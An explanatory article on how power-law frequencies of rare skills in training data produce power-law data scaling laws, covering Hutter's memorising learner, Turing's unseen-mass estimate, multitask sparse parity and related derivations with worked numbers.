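# How data scaling laws arise when rare skills appear in training data with power-law frequencies

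## Scaling laws, skills and power-law frequencies

A data scaling law is a formula that relates a machine-learning model's error to the number of examples in its training set. For neural networks the formula is usually a power law, so each time the training set doubles, the part of the error that more data can remove shrinks by the same factor. One explanation is that the power law comes from the data. Predicting text, for instance, requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, a few of which come up constantly while most hardly ever do. A larger training set contains more of the rare ones, and if their frequencies follow a power law, the error does too.

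### Test loss and reducible loss

A model's loss measures how bad its predictions are, and its test loss is the average loss over examples outside the training set. Language models usually use cross-entropy loss. Given the beginning of a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its loss at that point is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was one half, and 6.9 nats if it was one in a thousand.

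The average loss cannot fall to zero because text is partly unpredictable. Many words could follow "She opened the", and the earlier text often doesn't determine which one does. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted the loss on images, video and mathematics problems with a constant plus a power law. They called the constant the irreducible loss and the remainder the reducible loss. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, the constant was 3.12 nats per token when they varied model size and 3.13 when they varied the amount of computation. We would expect this agreement if the constant is a property of the data. They could not obtain a meaningful estimate of the constant for language, so the reducible loss for text depends on a constant that nobody had observed directly.

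For data scaling, the reducible loss is the test loss minus the loss that would remain with unlimited data. If the model is too small for its task, the remaining loss also includes loss from whatever the model cannot represent.

### Power laws and the cost of a small exponent

A data scaling law has the form

$$L(D) - L_\infty = c\,D^{-\beta},$$

where $D$ is the number of training examples, $L(D)$ the test loss, $L_\infty$ the floor, $c$ a constant and $\beta$ the data exponent. The formula assumes that data is the scarce resource: the model is big enough and training runs long enough that neither holds the loss up. Taking logarithms gives

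$$\log\big(L(D) - L_\infty\big) = \log c - \beta \log D,$$

so a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes shows a straight line with slope $-\beta$. Subtracting the floor first matters. The total loss traces a curve that flattens as it nears the floor, and anyone who fits a straight line to that curve gets an exponent that is too small.

Even after the subtraction, the line starts only above some training set size and may end at a larger one. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) describe three regions as the training set grows. Models first do little better than guessing, then improve according to a power law, and finally reach a region where irreducible error dominates. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can change from one regime to another.

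Halving the reducible loss requires $2^{1/\beta}$ times as much training data. That is 4 times as much when $\beta = 0.5$, and $2^{11}$, or 2,048, times as much when $\beta = 1/11$. In the second case, halving the loss again takes another factor of 2,048, for a total increase of more than four million times. Doubling the data removes 29% of the reducible loss when $\beta = 0.5$, but only 6% when $\beta = 1/11$.

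The value 1/11 is close to the exponent of about 0.095 that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported for language models. Their fit has no floor, so it describes the whole loss. At exactly 0.095, halving the loss takes about 1,500 times the data, compared with 2,048 times at 1/11. When exponents are this small, an error in the third decimal place changes the amount of data needed by hundreds of times the original training set.

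### From word frequencies to skills

The best-known power law in language is Zipf's law, named after the American linguist George Kingsley Zipf. When the words of a long text are ranked by frequency, the word at rank $r$ occurs roughly $1/r$ times as often as the word at rank 1. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. The count for "of" is close to the predicted half of the count for "the", while the count for "and" is about a quarter higher than the predicted third.

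The resulting distribution is lopsided. According to *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech*, 0.3% of the distinct words of English account for half of all word occurrences. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) tested three versions of the law on 31,075 English texts from Project Gutenberg, and the best version was statistically acceptable for about 40% of them. Zipf's law is therefore a good first approximation, but it is not accurate enough for work that needs the exponent to two decimal places.

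The rare-skills theory replaces the ranked list of words with a ranked list of skills. A skill is a separate piece of knowledge or ability that lowers the loss on examples that need it. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls it a quantum (plural quanta) and includes both retrieving a fact and executing an algorithm. Making a verb agree with a plural subject would be a common skill, since ordinary prose requires it every few lines. Adding four-digit numbers is a rare one. A model needs it to continue "2534 + 7261 =", an example from the paper, and few pages on the internet contain anything like that.

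Suppose, with invented figures, that one example in a hundred requires verb agreement and one in a million requires four-digit addition, and that learning either skill lowers the loss by 2 nats on the examples that require it. Learning agreement then lowers the average loss by 0.02 nats, while learning addition lowers it by 0.000002 nats, which is too little to see in a loss curve. The theory describes what happens when there are millions of skills as rare as addition.

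Words are easy to count, but there is no agreed list of the skills that English text requires, so the power law for skills is a hypothesis, and Michaud and colleagues present it as one. Zipf's law for words makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't establish it. Facts are perhaps a closer parallel to skills than words are, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes the popularity of entities, the things facts are about, as Zipfian too.

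### The frequency exponent and the tail

Number the skills by frequency, with rank 1 for the most common. The skill frequency $p_k$ is the probability that a randomly drawn example calls for the skill of rank $k$, and the hypothesis is

$$p_k = A\,k^{-(1+\alpha)}.$$

The constant $A$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\alpha$ is the frequency exponent. When it is smaller, the frequencies fall more slowly and rare skills make up more of the total probability.

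If the list of skills is infinite, $\alpha$ must be greater than 0. If $\alpha$ were 0, $p_k$ would equal $A/k$. The terms $1/k$ for ranks 3 and 4 add up to more than 1/2, as do those for ranks 5 to 8, ranks 9 to 16, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The sum therefore grows without limit, and no positive $A$ can make the frequencies add up to 1. For any $\alpha$ above 0, the terms $1/k^{1+\alpha}$ in the block that starts just after rank $2^j$ add up to at most $2^{-j\alpha}$, and these bounds have a finite sum. Zipf's law in its classic form, with frequency proportional to $1/r$, is the case $\alpha = 0$. It can describe the finite vocabulary of one book, but an infinite list needs a slightly steeper decline. With a finite list of skills any $\alpha$ is possible, but the power law in the loss stops once the list runs out.

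The tail beyond rank $n$ is the total frequency of all the skills rarer than the $n$ most common. Replacing the sum by an integral gives a good approximation when $n$ is large:

$$\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; A\int_n^\infty x^{-(1+\alpha)}\,dx \;=\; \frac{A}{\alpha}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the most common skill accounts for 61% of examples, and all the skills beyond rank 1,000 together account for only 0.06%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the skills beyond rank 1,000 account for 47% of examples and those beyond rank one million for 24%, even though the skill at rank one million appears in only about one example in 42 million.

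Rare skills matter a great deal together, though each matters very little. To derive the loss, Michaud and colleagues assume in the simplest case that each example requires a single skill and that learning any skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that require it. A model that has learned only the $n$ most common skills then has a reducible loss proportional to the combined frequency of the remaining skills, and so to $n^{-\alpha}$. Doubling $n$ multiplies this loss by $2^{-\alpha}$, whatever the value of $n$. The average loss falls smoothly even if the model learns each skill all at once.

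More data reaches further down the list, but with diminishing returns, because the skill at rank $2n$ is $2^{1+\alpha}$ times as rare as the skill at rank $n$. The data exponent therefore has to be smaller than $\alpha$, and the theory predicts

$$\beta = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\beta$ is $1/11$ when $\alpha = 0.1$ and $0.5$ when $\alpha = 1$. It stays below 1 however large $\alpha$ is.

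### Origins of the explanation

Hestness and colleagues, at the Chinese company Baidu, used roughly 50 years of processor time to train networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on training sets of increasing size. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) lists several earlier reports of power laws for single tasks, but the Baidu study covered a wider range. Its measured exponents usually lay between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas existing theory mostly gave 0.5 or 1. Better architectures lowered the whole error curve but did not change its slope, which suggests that the slope is related to the data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues extended the measurements for language, and Henighan and colleagues extended them to images, video and mathematics.

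As data grows, any reasonable model with a fixed, finite number of parameters eventually has a scaling exponent of 1/2 or 1. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) conjectured that smaller exponents require data of unbounded complexity, and derived $\beta = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$ for a very simple learner, a table that memorises the labels of items with Zipf frequencies.

The construction resembles the Santa Fe process, an older model from the mathematics of language. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, points out that Hutter had rediscovered this process, which Dębowski had described earlier. Each token consists of a number $k$, drawn from a Zipf distribution, and the $k$-th bit of a fixed random sequence. The bit is unpredictable the first time $k$ appears and known after that.

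Michaud and colleagues independently arrived at the same exponent and interpreted the items as skills. They wanted to explain both why the average loss of large models falls smoothly and why particular abilities can appear suddenly. To test the idea, they built multitask sparse parity, an artificial task made of many small puzzles whose frequencies follow a power law. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) then devised a simplified learner for this task and solved its training exactly, including the constants. Their data exponent matches the one found by Hutter and by Michaud and colleagues.

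*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds on this formula to describe models that make many passes over a limited corpus. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the broader view, that scaling laws reflect the statistics of the data, as a leading hypothesis. It also cautions that the exponents need not be universal and that even the power-law form could be an artefact of how researchers fit their curves.

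### Other notations for the exponents

Hutter, Michaud and colleagues, and Nam and colleagues all write the frequencies as $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, up to a constant. Other authors use a single letter for the whole exponent. In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) write $k^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, so their data exponent is $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$. Dębowski also uses a single letter, $\alpha_Z$. Subtracting 1 from the single-letter frequency exponent converts it to Hutter's $\alpha$, and the results then agree. For example, Zou and colleagues' $\alpha = 1.5$ is Hutter's $\alpha = 0.5$, and both formulas give $\beta = 1/3$. Putting 1.5 directly into $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ would wrongly give 0.6, which implies that halving the reducible loss takes about three times the data instead of eight times.

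Papers on measured scaling laws use these letters differently. In Kaplan and colleagues' notation, which surveys such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) have kept, $\alpha_D$ is a data exponent, so it corresponds to $\beta$, not to the frequency exponent. Hestness and colleagues write the data exponent as a negative number, $\beta_g$, and use $\alpha$ for the constant that multiplies the power law.

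## Deriving the loss curve when one example is enough

Hutter analysed a learner that memorises labels in a table. Each example consists of a whole number $k$, drawn with probability $p_k$, and a noiseless label that depends only on $k$. The learner stores every pair it sees in training. On a test example, it looks up the number and returns the stored label, which is always correct because the same number always has the same label. If the number is not in the table, Hutter counts one error.

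Each number stands for a skill that can be learned from one example. If loss is measured in units of the extra loss that a missing skill causes, the reducible loss equals the unseen mass, which is the total frequency of the skills that do not occur in the training set. If a missing skill adds 2 nats to the loss, every figure below doubles and the exponent stays the same. Changing the loss function also leaves the exponent the same. For example, a learner that guesses among $K$ labels when it meets an unknown number is right one time in $K$, which multiplies the whole error curve by $1 - 1/K$.

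The derivation assumes independent sampling. It also assumes that no skill needs a second example, which noisy labels would make necessary.

### The expected unseen mass

A test example causes an error if it calls for some skill $k$ and none of the $D$ training examples did. Averaged over all the training sets that could have come up, the unseen mass is

$$U(D) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p_k\,(1-p_k)^D.$$

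The factor $p_k$ is the probability that the test example requires skill $k$. The probability that a given training example does not require it is $1-p_k$, and since the examples are independent, the probability that none of the $D$ training examples requires it is $(1-p_k)^D$.

A rarer skill is more likely to be missing from the training data, but fewer test examples need it. Suppose $D = 10{,}000$. A skill with frequency 1 in 1,000 should turn up about ten times, and the chance that it never does is 0.000045, so it adds almost nothing to the loss. A skill with frequency 1 in a million is missing 99% of the time, but a test example hardly ever needs it. A skill adds the most to the loss when its frequency is $1/D$, which here is 1 in 10,000. Such a skill is missing with probability $1/e$, or 37%, and adds 0.000037.

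As $D$ grows, each skill's contribution to the loss decays exponentially, fastest for common skills. A sum of exponentials can still fall as a power law if there are always rarer skills, in the right proportions, to make up most of the remaining loss.

### From the sum to the power law

We now substitute $p_k = A\,k^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and replace $(1-p_k)^D$ with $e^{-Dp_k}$. The two are nearly equal when $p_k$ is small. For the few common skills they can differ by a large factor, but both are then close to zero, so neither matters to the loss.

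The second step replaces the sum over ranks by an integral:

$$U(D) \approx \int_0^\infty A\,x^{-(1+\alpha)}\,e^{-DA\,x^{-(1+\alpha)}}\,dx.$$

Starting the integral at 0 instead of 1 adds almost nothing, because the exponential makes the integrand tiny at low ranks. Hutter bounds the error of the integral by $1/(eD)$ plus terms that vanish faster. This bound shrinks faster than $D^{-\beta}$ because $\beta$ is below 1.

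The third step changes the variable from the rank $x$ to $v = DA\,x^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the average number of training examples that call for the skill at rank $x$. Solving for the rank gives $x = (AD/v)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, and the integral becomes

$$U(D) \approx \frac{(AD)^{1/(1+\alpha)}}{(1+\alpha)\,D}\int_0^\infty v^{-1/(1+\alpha)}\,e^{-v}\,dv.$$

The remaining integral does not contain $D$. It is a fixed number, $\Gamma(\beta)$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, the standard extension of the factorial to fractions. In front of it, $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ divided by $D$ leaves $D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. Hence

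$$U(D) \approx \frac{A^{1/(1+\alpha)}\,\Gamma(\beta)}{1+\alpha}\;D^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

The loss curve is a power law because more data only rescales the boundary between seen and unseen skills. The boundary moves to higher ranks, but its shape as a function of $v$ stays the same.

### A shorter route to the exponent

The exponent also follows without any calculus beyond the tail formula. A training set of $D$ examples reaches roughly to the rank $n$ at which a skill is expected once, so $D\,p_n = 1$. Solving $DA\,n^{-(1+\alpha)} = 1$ gives

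$$n = (AD)^{1/(1+\alpha)}.$$

Putting this $n$ into the tail formula, $(A/\alpha)\,n^{-\alpha}$, gives $D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$ again.

This argument assumes that the training set contains every skill up to rank $n$ and none beyond it. With $\alpha = 1$, a skill at rank $n/2$ is actually missing 2% of the time, and one at rank $2n$ is present 22% of the time. About 84% of the expected loss comes from ranks beyond $n$, and the other 16% from more common skills that the training set missed by chance. Even so, the assumption overstates the loss by at most 13%, because the exact constant is the approximate one multiplied by $\Gamma(1+\beta)$, which lies between 0.885 and 1 for every $\beta$ between 0 and 1.

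Zou and colleagues generalize the shortcut to any resource: more of it moves a frontier down the list of skills, and the loss is the tail beyond the frontier. They call the frontier sharp if the zone of half-learned skills becomes negligible compared with the frontier's rank. One-example learning doesn't meet that definition, because the half-learned zone still spans $n/2$ to $2n$ whether there are ten thousand examples or ten billion. Their exponent is still right, because a zone whose width stays proportional to the frontier's rank changes only the constant in the loss curve.

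### A worked case, and the constant A

Let $\alpha = 1$. The frequencies are $A/k^2$, and because the sum of $1/k^2$ over all ranks is $\pi^2/6$, they add up to 1 only if $A = 6/\pi^2 \approx 0.608$. With $\Gamma(1/2) = \sqrt{\pi}$, the formula gives

$$U(D) \approx 0.691\,D^{-1/2}.$$

The loss falls from about 0.069 at $D = 100$ to 0.0069 at $D = 10{,}000$, so a hundred times as much data reduces it by 90%. For $D = 10{,}000$, the shortcut gives a frontier at rank 78 and a loss of 0.0078.

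With $\alpha = 0.1$, the constant is about 1.12 and the loss falls slowly, from 0.74 at $D = 100$ to 0.48 at $D = 10{,}000$.

Hutter gives the constant for $\alpha = 1$ as 0.886 instead of 0.691, with the same exponent, because he normalizes the frequencies differently. He sets $A = \alpha$, which makes the integral of the frequencies from 1 to infinity equal to 1, though a pure power law with that constant would sum to 1.64. The experiments in the paper evidently used slightly different frequencies, since the most common item has probability 0.5 when $\alpha = 1$ and 0.067 when $\alpha = 0.1$. Both values fit the form $k^{-\alpha} - (k+1)^{-\alpha}$. Frequencies of this form sum to exactly 1 and approach $\alpha\,k^{-(1+\alpha)}$ at high ranks, so 0.886 is the right constant for them. The slopes of curves from two papers, or from a paper and a measurement, can be compared directly, but comparing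 their heights requires checking which value of $A$ each author used.

Hutter calculated the exact expected curves for these synthetic frequencies and fitted power laws to the curves. The fitted exponents were close to the predicted 0.5 and 0.091, and the fits were poor only at very small $D$. The approximation becomes good once the most common item is expected to appear about twice, which takes roughly 4 examples for $\alpha = 1$ and 30 for $\alpha = 0.1$. The agreement confirms the algebra but doesn't test whether neural networks learn in this way.

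### How fast new skills turn up

The unseen mass is also the probability that the next example brings a skill the training set did not have. Adding up these probabilities from the first example to the last gives the expected number of distinct skills seen:

$$K(D) \approx \Gamma(\beta)\,(AD)^{1/(1+\alpha)}.$$

In the worked case, about 138 distinct skills have turned up after 10,000 examples.

Under Heaps' law, the vocabulary of a text grows in the same way, as a power of its length with an exponent below 1. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) surveys the theory of balls thrown into infinitely many boxes, which Samuel Karlin first developed systematically in 1967. A ball corresponds to an example and a box to a skill. Karlin proved that for any fixed frequencies, the number of occupied boxes divided by its expected value tends to 1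 with probability one. For power-law frequencies, Gnedin and colleagues show that the unseen mass of a single growing sample also follows its power law with probability one. The law therefore applies to a single training set, not only to an average over possible training sets.

The growth exponent $1/(1+\alpha)$ and the data exponent $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ add up to 1 and are easy to confuse. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, summarises Hutter's model with the correct sum but then gives the loss exponent as $\beta = 1/(1+\alpha)$, which is the growth exponent. Both exponents equal one half at $\alpha = 1$, so checking that value does not reveal the error. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the wrong formula gives 0.91 instead of 0.091, so doubling the data would remove 47% of the loss instead of 6%. The wrong formula also implies that data with more weight in rare skills is easier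 to learn. Levi's own results, which concern repeated attempts by a model that has already memorised everything, do not depend on this exponent. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) restates Hutter's result correctly.

### Estimating the unseen mass without knowing the frequencies

The formulas so far require $A$ and $\alpha$. If the true frequencies are unknown, we can still estimate the unseen mass from a set of examples, each labelled with the skill it requires, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

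Remove one example from a training set of $D$ and look for its skill among the other $D-1$. The search fails exactly when the example was the only one of its kind. The fraction of examples whose skill occurs once is therefore a fair estimate of how often a fresh example would call for something new. Writing $K_1$ for the number of skills that occur exactly once, the estimate is

$$\hat U = \frac{K_1}{D}.$$

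For any frequencies, the average of $K_1$ is $D\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{D-1}$, so the average of $\hat U$ is exactly the expected unseen mass after $D-1$ examples. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, note that for $D$ examples the estimate is too high on average, by less than $1/D$.

Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published the formula, credited it to Turing, and applied it to moths, words and chess openings. A light trap at Rothamsted in England had caught 15,609 moths of 240 species, 35 of which appeared once, so about one moth in 450 in the wider population belonged to a species missing from the sample. A sample of 43,989 words of American newspaper English contained 6,001 distinct words, 2,976 of which appeared once, so someone who knew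 only those 6,001 would meet an unknown word about once in every 15 words. In 385 chess games, Good found 174 different openings, counting the first three moves on each side. Of these, 126 occurred once, so a third of future games would have an opening missing from the sample.

Good's foreigner is a learner who masters a word after one example, and the learner's loss is the rate of unknown words. Good's formula and Karlin's growth law for items seen once together already imply the exponent that Hutter published in 2021. Hutter names a third predecessor, Anne Chao, whose 1981 paper on the probability of discovering a new species uses a formally equivalent model. Chao sought to estimate that probability from data when the frequencies are unknown, while Hutter assumed the frequencies and derived the learning curve they produce.

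The estimate's reliability depends on how quickly skill frequencies fall. In the worked case with 10,000 examples, about 69 skills occur once, and the estimate is typically off by about 15% of the true unseen mass. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that for power-law tails the relative error shrinks at least as fast as $D^{-1/(2+2\alpha)}$, up to slowly varying factors, and that no other estimator can do much better. The method fails when frequencies fall exponentially. If each skill is half as common as the one before, only one or two skills occur once on average, however large the sample. Sometimes none do, and the estimate is then zero even though the unseen mass is not. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator, including Turing's formula, has a small relative error for every possible distribution.

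### Reading the exponent off the counts

Items seen once also reveal $\alpha$. There are about $D\,U(D)$ of them among $K(D)$ distinct skills, and dividing one formula by the other gives

$$\frac{K_1}{K} \to \frac{1}{1+\alpha} = 1 - \beta.$$

In the worked case half of the 138 distinct skills have occurred once. Subtracting the share from 1 gives the predicted data exponent directly.

Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that the share seen once is one of a family of estimates of $1/(1+\alpha)$, which they write as $\alpha$. For any $r$, the estimate is $r$ times the number of skills seen exactly $r$ times, divided by the number seen at least $r$ times. If the frequencies follow a power law, all of these ratios tend to the same value. If the ratios differ by more than chance would explain, the frequencies do not follow a single power law over the range that the sample covers.

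Shakespeare's vocabulary fails this test. Efron and Thisted (1976) list how many words occur once, twice, three times and so on in the complete works. Of 31,534 distinct words, 14,376 occur once, a share of 0.46. The ratio rises to 0.51 for words that occur twice, 0.54 for three times, 0.58 for five times and 0.65 for ten times. The first value corresponds to $\alpha \approx 1.2$ and a data exponent of 0.54, the last to $\alpha \approx 0.5$ and a data exponent of 0.35. The rarest words evidently thin out faster than the moderately rare ones. (Words in a text are not independent draws, which may account for part of the drift.)

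Good's newspaper sample shows the same drift. The number of words that occur $r$ times was close to 6,001 divided by $r^2 + r$, for $r$ up to about 15, which makes the successive ratios 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The share of words seen once gives an estimate of $\alpha = 1$, while the ratio for words seen three times gives 1/3. The ratios at small $r$ are the ones to use for predicting how the loss will continue to fall, because they describe the skills that the data barely covers.

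We can make a similar check by counting distinct skills as the data grows. Under a power law, doubling the data multiplies this count by $2^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, which in the worked case means 57 new skills between 10,000 and 20,000 examples. If far fewer appear, the collection is running out of new skills.

All of these checks depend on knowing which skill each example requires. This is easy to identify for words and artificial tasks, but nobody has a list of a language model's skills, so someone would first have to propose a way to assign skills to examples.

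### Other frequency distributions

The sum for $U(D)$ holds for any distribution of frequencies. The table compares four distributions to show how much the result depends on the power law.

| Skill frequencies | Expected unseen mass | $D = 100$ | $D = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, $\alpha = 0.1$ | $1.12\,D^{-1/11}$ | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Power law, $\alpha = 1$ | $0.69\,D^{-1/2}$ | 0.069 | 0.0069 |
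| Each skill half as common as the last | about $1.44/D$ | 0.014 | 0.00014 |
| 100 equally common skills | $0.99^D$ | 0.37 | $2 \times 10^{-44}$ |

With $m$ equally common skills, the unseen mass is $(1-1/m)^D$, or roughly $e^{-D/m}$. The loss stays high until $D$ is comparable to $m$ and then falls quickly, because each skill typically first appears after about $m$ examples.

Frequencies that fall exponentially, as $e^{-\gamma k}$, give a loss of about $1/(\gamma D)$. This is also a power law, but its exponent is 1 for every $\gamma$. Hutter shows that if infinitely many skills have positive frequency, the loss cannot decay much faster than this, because there are always arbitrarily large training sets for which it is at least a constant divided by $D$. So a power law in the loss is not in itself evidence of a power law in the frequencies. Within this model, an exponent well below 1 is stronger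 evidence, and the small exponents measured for language models rule out exponentially falling frequencies if the model applies to them.

A real list of skills may be long but finite. Suppose it follows the power law up to rank $M$ and then stops. The loss follows the usual curve at first. Once $D$ is much larger than $1/p_M$, only the rarest skills are still missing, and the loss falls exponentially, as $e^{-Dp_M}$ apart from a slowly changing factor.

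The loss curve departs from the power law long before there is enough data to expect one example of the rarest skill. Take $\alpha = 1$ and $M = 1{,}000$, so that the rarest skill occurs once in 1.64 million examples. The loss is 10% below the power law at about 13,000 examples, because a tenth of the infinite list's unseen mass of 0.0061 lies beyond rank 1,000, where the finite list has no skills. At 1.64 million examples the loss is 84% below the power law, and with ten times more data it is about one billionth. The curve steepens gradually over a long stretch between the straight line and the collapse. A power law would fit that stretch reasonably well, but the fitted exponent would be too large.

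### Hutter's test on text

Hutter's one test on natural data runs into this problem. It uses the first 20,469 words of a book in the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection of files for comparing compression programs. Hutter counted how often each word occurs, treated the counts as the true frequencies, and calculated the learning curve for a task that assigns a class to each word. The task can be any classification because the learner only memorises.

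The word frequencies were close to Zipf's law with $\alpha \approx 0$, and more than half of the distinct words occurred only once. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well at moderate dataset sizes, but at larger sizes the true error fell faster than the fitted curve.

Two features of the counts explain this. The excerpt contains a finite number of distinct words, so the curve must end in an exponential. Thousands of words also share the lowest frequency, 1 in 20,469, so they behave like a block of equally common skills. Both features result partly from counting words in an excerpt of limited length. A longer text would have included new words, probably many, since a large share of the words in the excerpt appear only once.

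The test therefore illustrates how a finite list produces an approximate power law over a limited range, but it cannot confirm the formula for $\beta$. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula gives $\beta = 0$, which would mean no learning, and Hutter notes that the approximation is invalid there. The test also did not involve a neural network.

### How noisy the curve is

The loss calculated so far is an average. A measured loss can differ from it because of two sources of randomness, one far larger than the other.

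The first source of noise is the choice of test examples. Hutter's learner has a loss of either 0 or 1 on each test example. If the expected loss is $U$, the standard deviation of the loss on one example is $\sqrt{U(1-U)}$, which is much larger than $U$ when $U$ is small. After 10,000 training examples in the worked case, the expected loss is 0.0069 and the standard deviation is 0.083, twelve times as much. Measuring the loss to within 10% then takes about 14,000 test examples. This number grows in proportion to $1/U$, so the relative error on a fixed test set increases as the learner improves.

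The second comes from the training set. One sample of 10,000 examples happens to include a certain rare skill and another does not, so the unseen mass itself varies from sample to sample. Many rare skills contribute to it, however, and their luck largely averages out. From Karlin's theory Ben-Hamou and colleagues derive a variance proportional to $D^{1/(1+\alpha)-2}$. Taking the square root and dividing by the mean gives

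$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of the unseen mass}}{\text{mean}} \;\propto\; D^{-1/(2+2\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the relative spread is 22% at 100 examples and 7% at 10,000. The spread is smaller when the tail is heavier, because more skills share the unseen mass, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ it is 0.3% at 10,000 examples.

Hutter found that the learner's average error over all of training follows a power law with the same exponent $\beta$. The learner predicts each example before storing it and makes one error per skill, when that skill first appears, so its average error is the number of distinct skills seen divided by $D$. In the worked case this is 0.0138, twice the loss at the end of the run, so the power law has a larger constant.

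One training run at each dataset size is therefore enough to trace the curve, if the test set is large or the errors are averaged over the run. If a memorising learner trained on independently sampled data still shows large irregularities under those conditions, chance variation in the sampling cannot explain them.

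## Deciding how many examples a skill needs

The formula for the unseen mass counts a skill as learned once it appears in the training data. Hutter's table is designed to learn this way, but a new neural network cannot add after seeing one sum. The number of examples a skill needs depends on how much of the skill each example reveals and on what the learner can already do. Needing more examples per skill raises the loss curve but usually doesn't change its slope. The slope does change if rare skills need more examples than common ones.

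### Facts and rules

Facts are the best case for learning from one example. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes the computer scientists Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary facts, which a learner has to observe, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary. It can't be inferred from other data, but one sentence states it completely, so a learner that can read and store that sentence needs only one example. A worked sum, in contrast, shows only one consequence of the rules of addition.

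In 2020 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that a good learner should memorise even examples that resemble nothing else in its training set. Such an example typically comes from a group with a frequency of about $1/D$, and many test examples come from such groups when the data has a long tail. In the rare-skills model, the skills that occur exactly once in the training set have, on average, a total frequency of $\beta$ times the unseen mass, so ignoring them multiplies the loss by $1+\beta$. The loss rises by 50% when $\alpha = 1$ and by 9% when $\alpha = 0.1$.

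A learner needs at least one example of an arbitrary fact to learn it, so the unseen mass limits how accurate any learner can be. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies this limit to hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. It derives a lower bound on errors for any training algorithm from the share of training prompts that appear exactly once, which is Turing's estimate of the unseen mass. Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound covered only calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often they are right. In controlled experiments, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found less hallucination when fewer facts appeared only once. Giving selected training examples extra weight made the models miscalibrated and cut hallucination by up to 40%, with no loss of accuracy.

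### Multitask sparse parity

To see how many examples it takes for a network to learn a skill, we need a task whose skills we can list, such as the multitask sparse parity task of Michaud and colleagues. Each input is a string of zeros and ones in two parts. Exactly one of the control bits in the first part is 1, and its position indicates which puzzle to solve. The bits in the second part are random.

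Each puzzle has its own small, fixed set of positions in the second part. The answer is 0 if those positions contain an even number of ones and 1 if they contain an odd number. For example, if puzzle 2 uses positions 2, 7 and 9, and the bits there are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 0. The learner has to work out the positions from the inputs and answers it receives. Knowing two of the three positions does not help predict the answer, because the third bit is equally likely to keep or reverse it.

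Each puzzle is a skill whose frequency the experimenter sets by drawing puzzle $k$ with probability proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Michaud and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.4$, 500 puzzles and 100 random bits, with three of those bit positions assigned to each puzzle.

### A learner with the skills built in

The simplified learner of Nam and colleagues is a multilinear model with the output

$$f(i,x) = \sum_k a_k\,b_k\,g_k(i,x),$$

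where $i$ is the number of the puzzle and $x$ the random bits. The skill function $g_k$ gives the correct answer to puzzle $k$, written as $+1$ or $-1$, and is zero on every other puzzle. The target is $S\,g_k$, where $S$ is a fixed scale. Training therefore only has to bring each product $a_k b_k$ to $S$.

Write $R_k$ for the product $a_k b_k$, the strength of skill $k$. Under gradient descent in very small steps on the squared error, the strength follows

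$$\frac{R_k(T)}{S} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{S}{R_k(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2\eta S\,(d_k/D)\,T}}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of training steps, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $d_k$ is the number of training examples that call for skill $k$. If $d_k = 0$, the exponential stays at 1 and the strength stays at its small starting value. If $d_k$ is 1 or more, the exponential shrinks to zero as $T$ grows and the strength approaches $S$. One example is therefore enough with enough training, and the reducible loss is then proportional to the unseen mass.

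Learning a rare skill can take a long time, however. With 10,000 training examples, $\eta = S = 1$ and a starting strength of 0.01, a skill with 100 examples is half learned after about 230 steps, and a skill with one example after about 23,000. The number of steps therefore has to grow at least in proportion to $D$.

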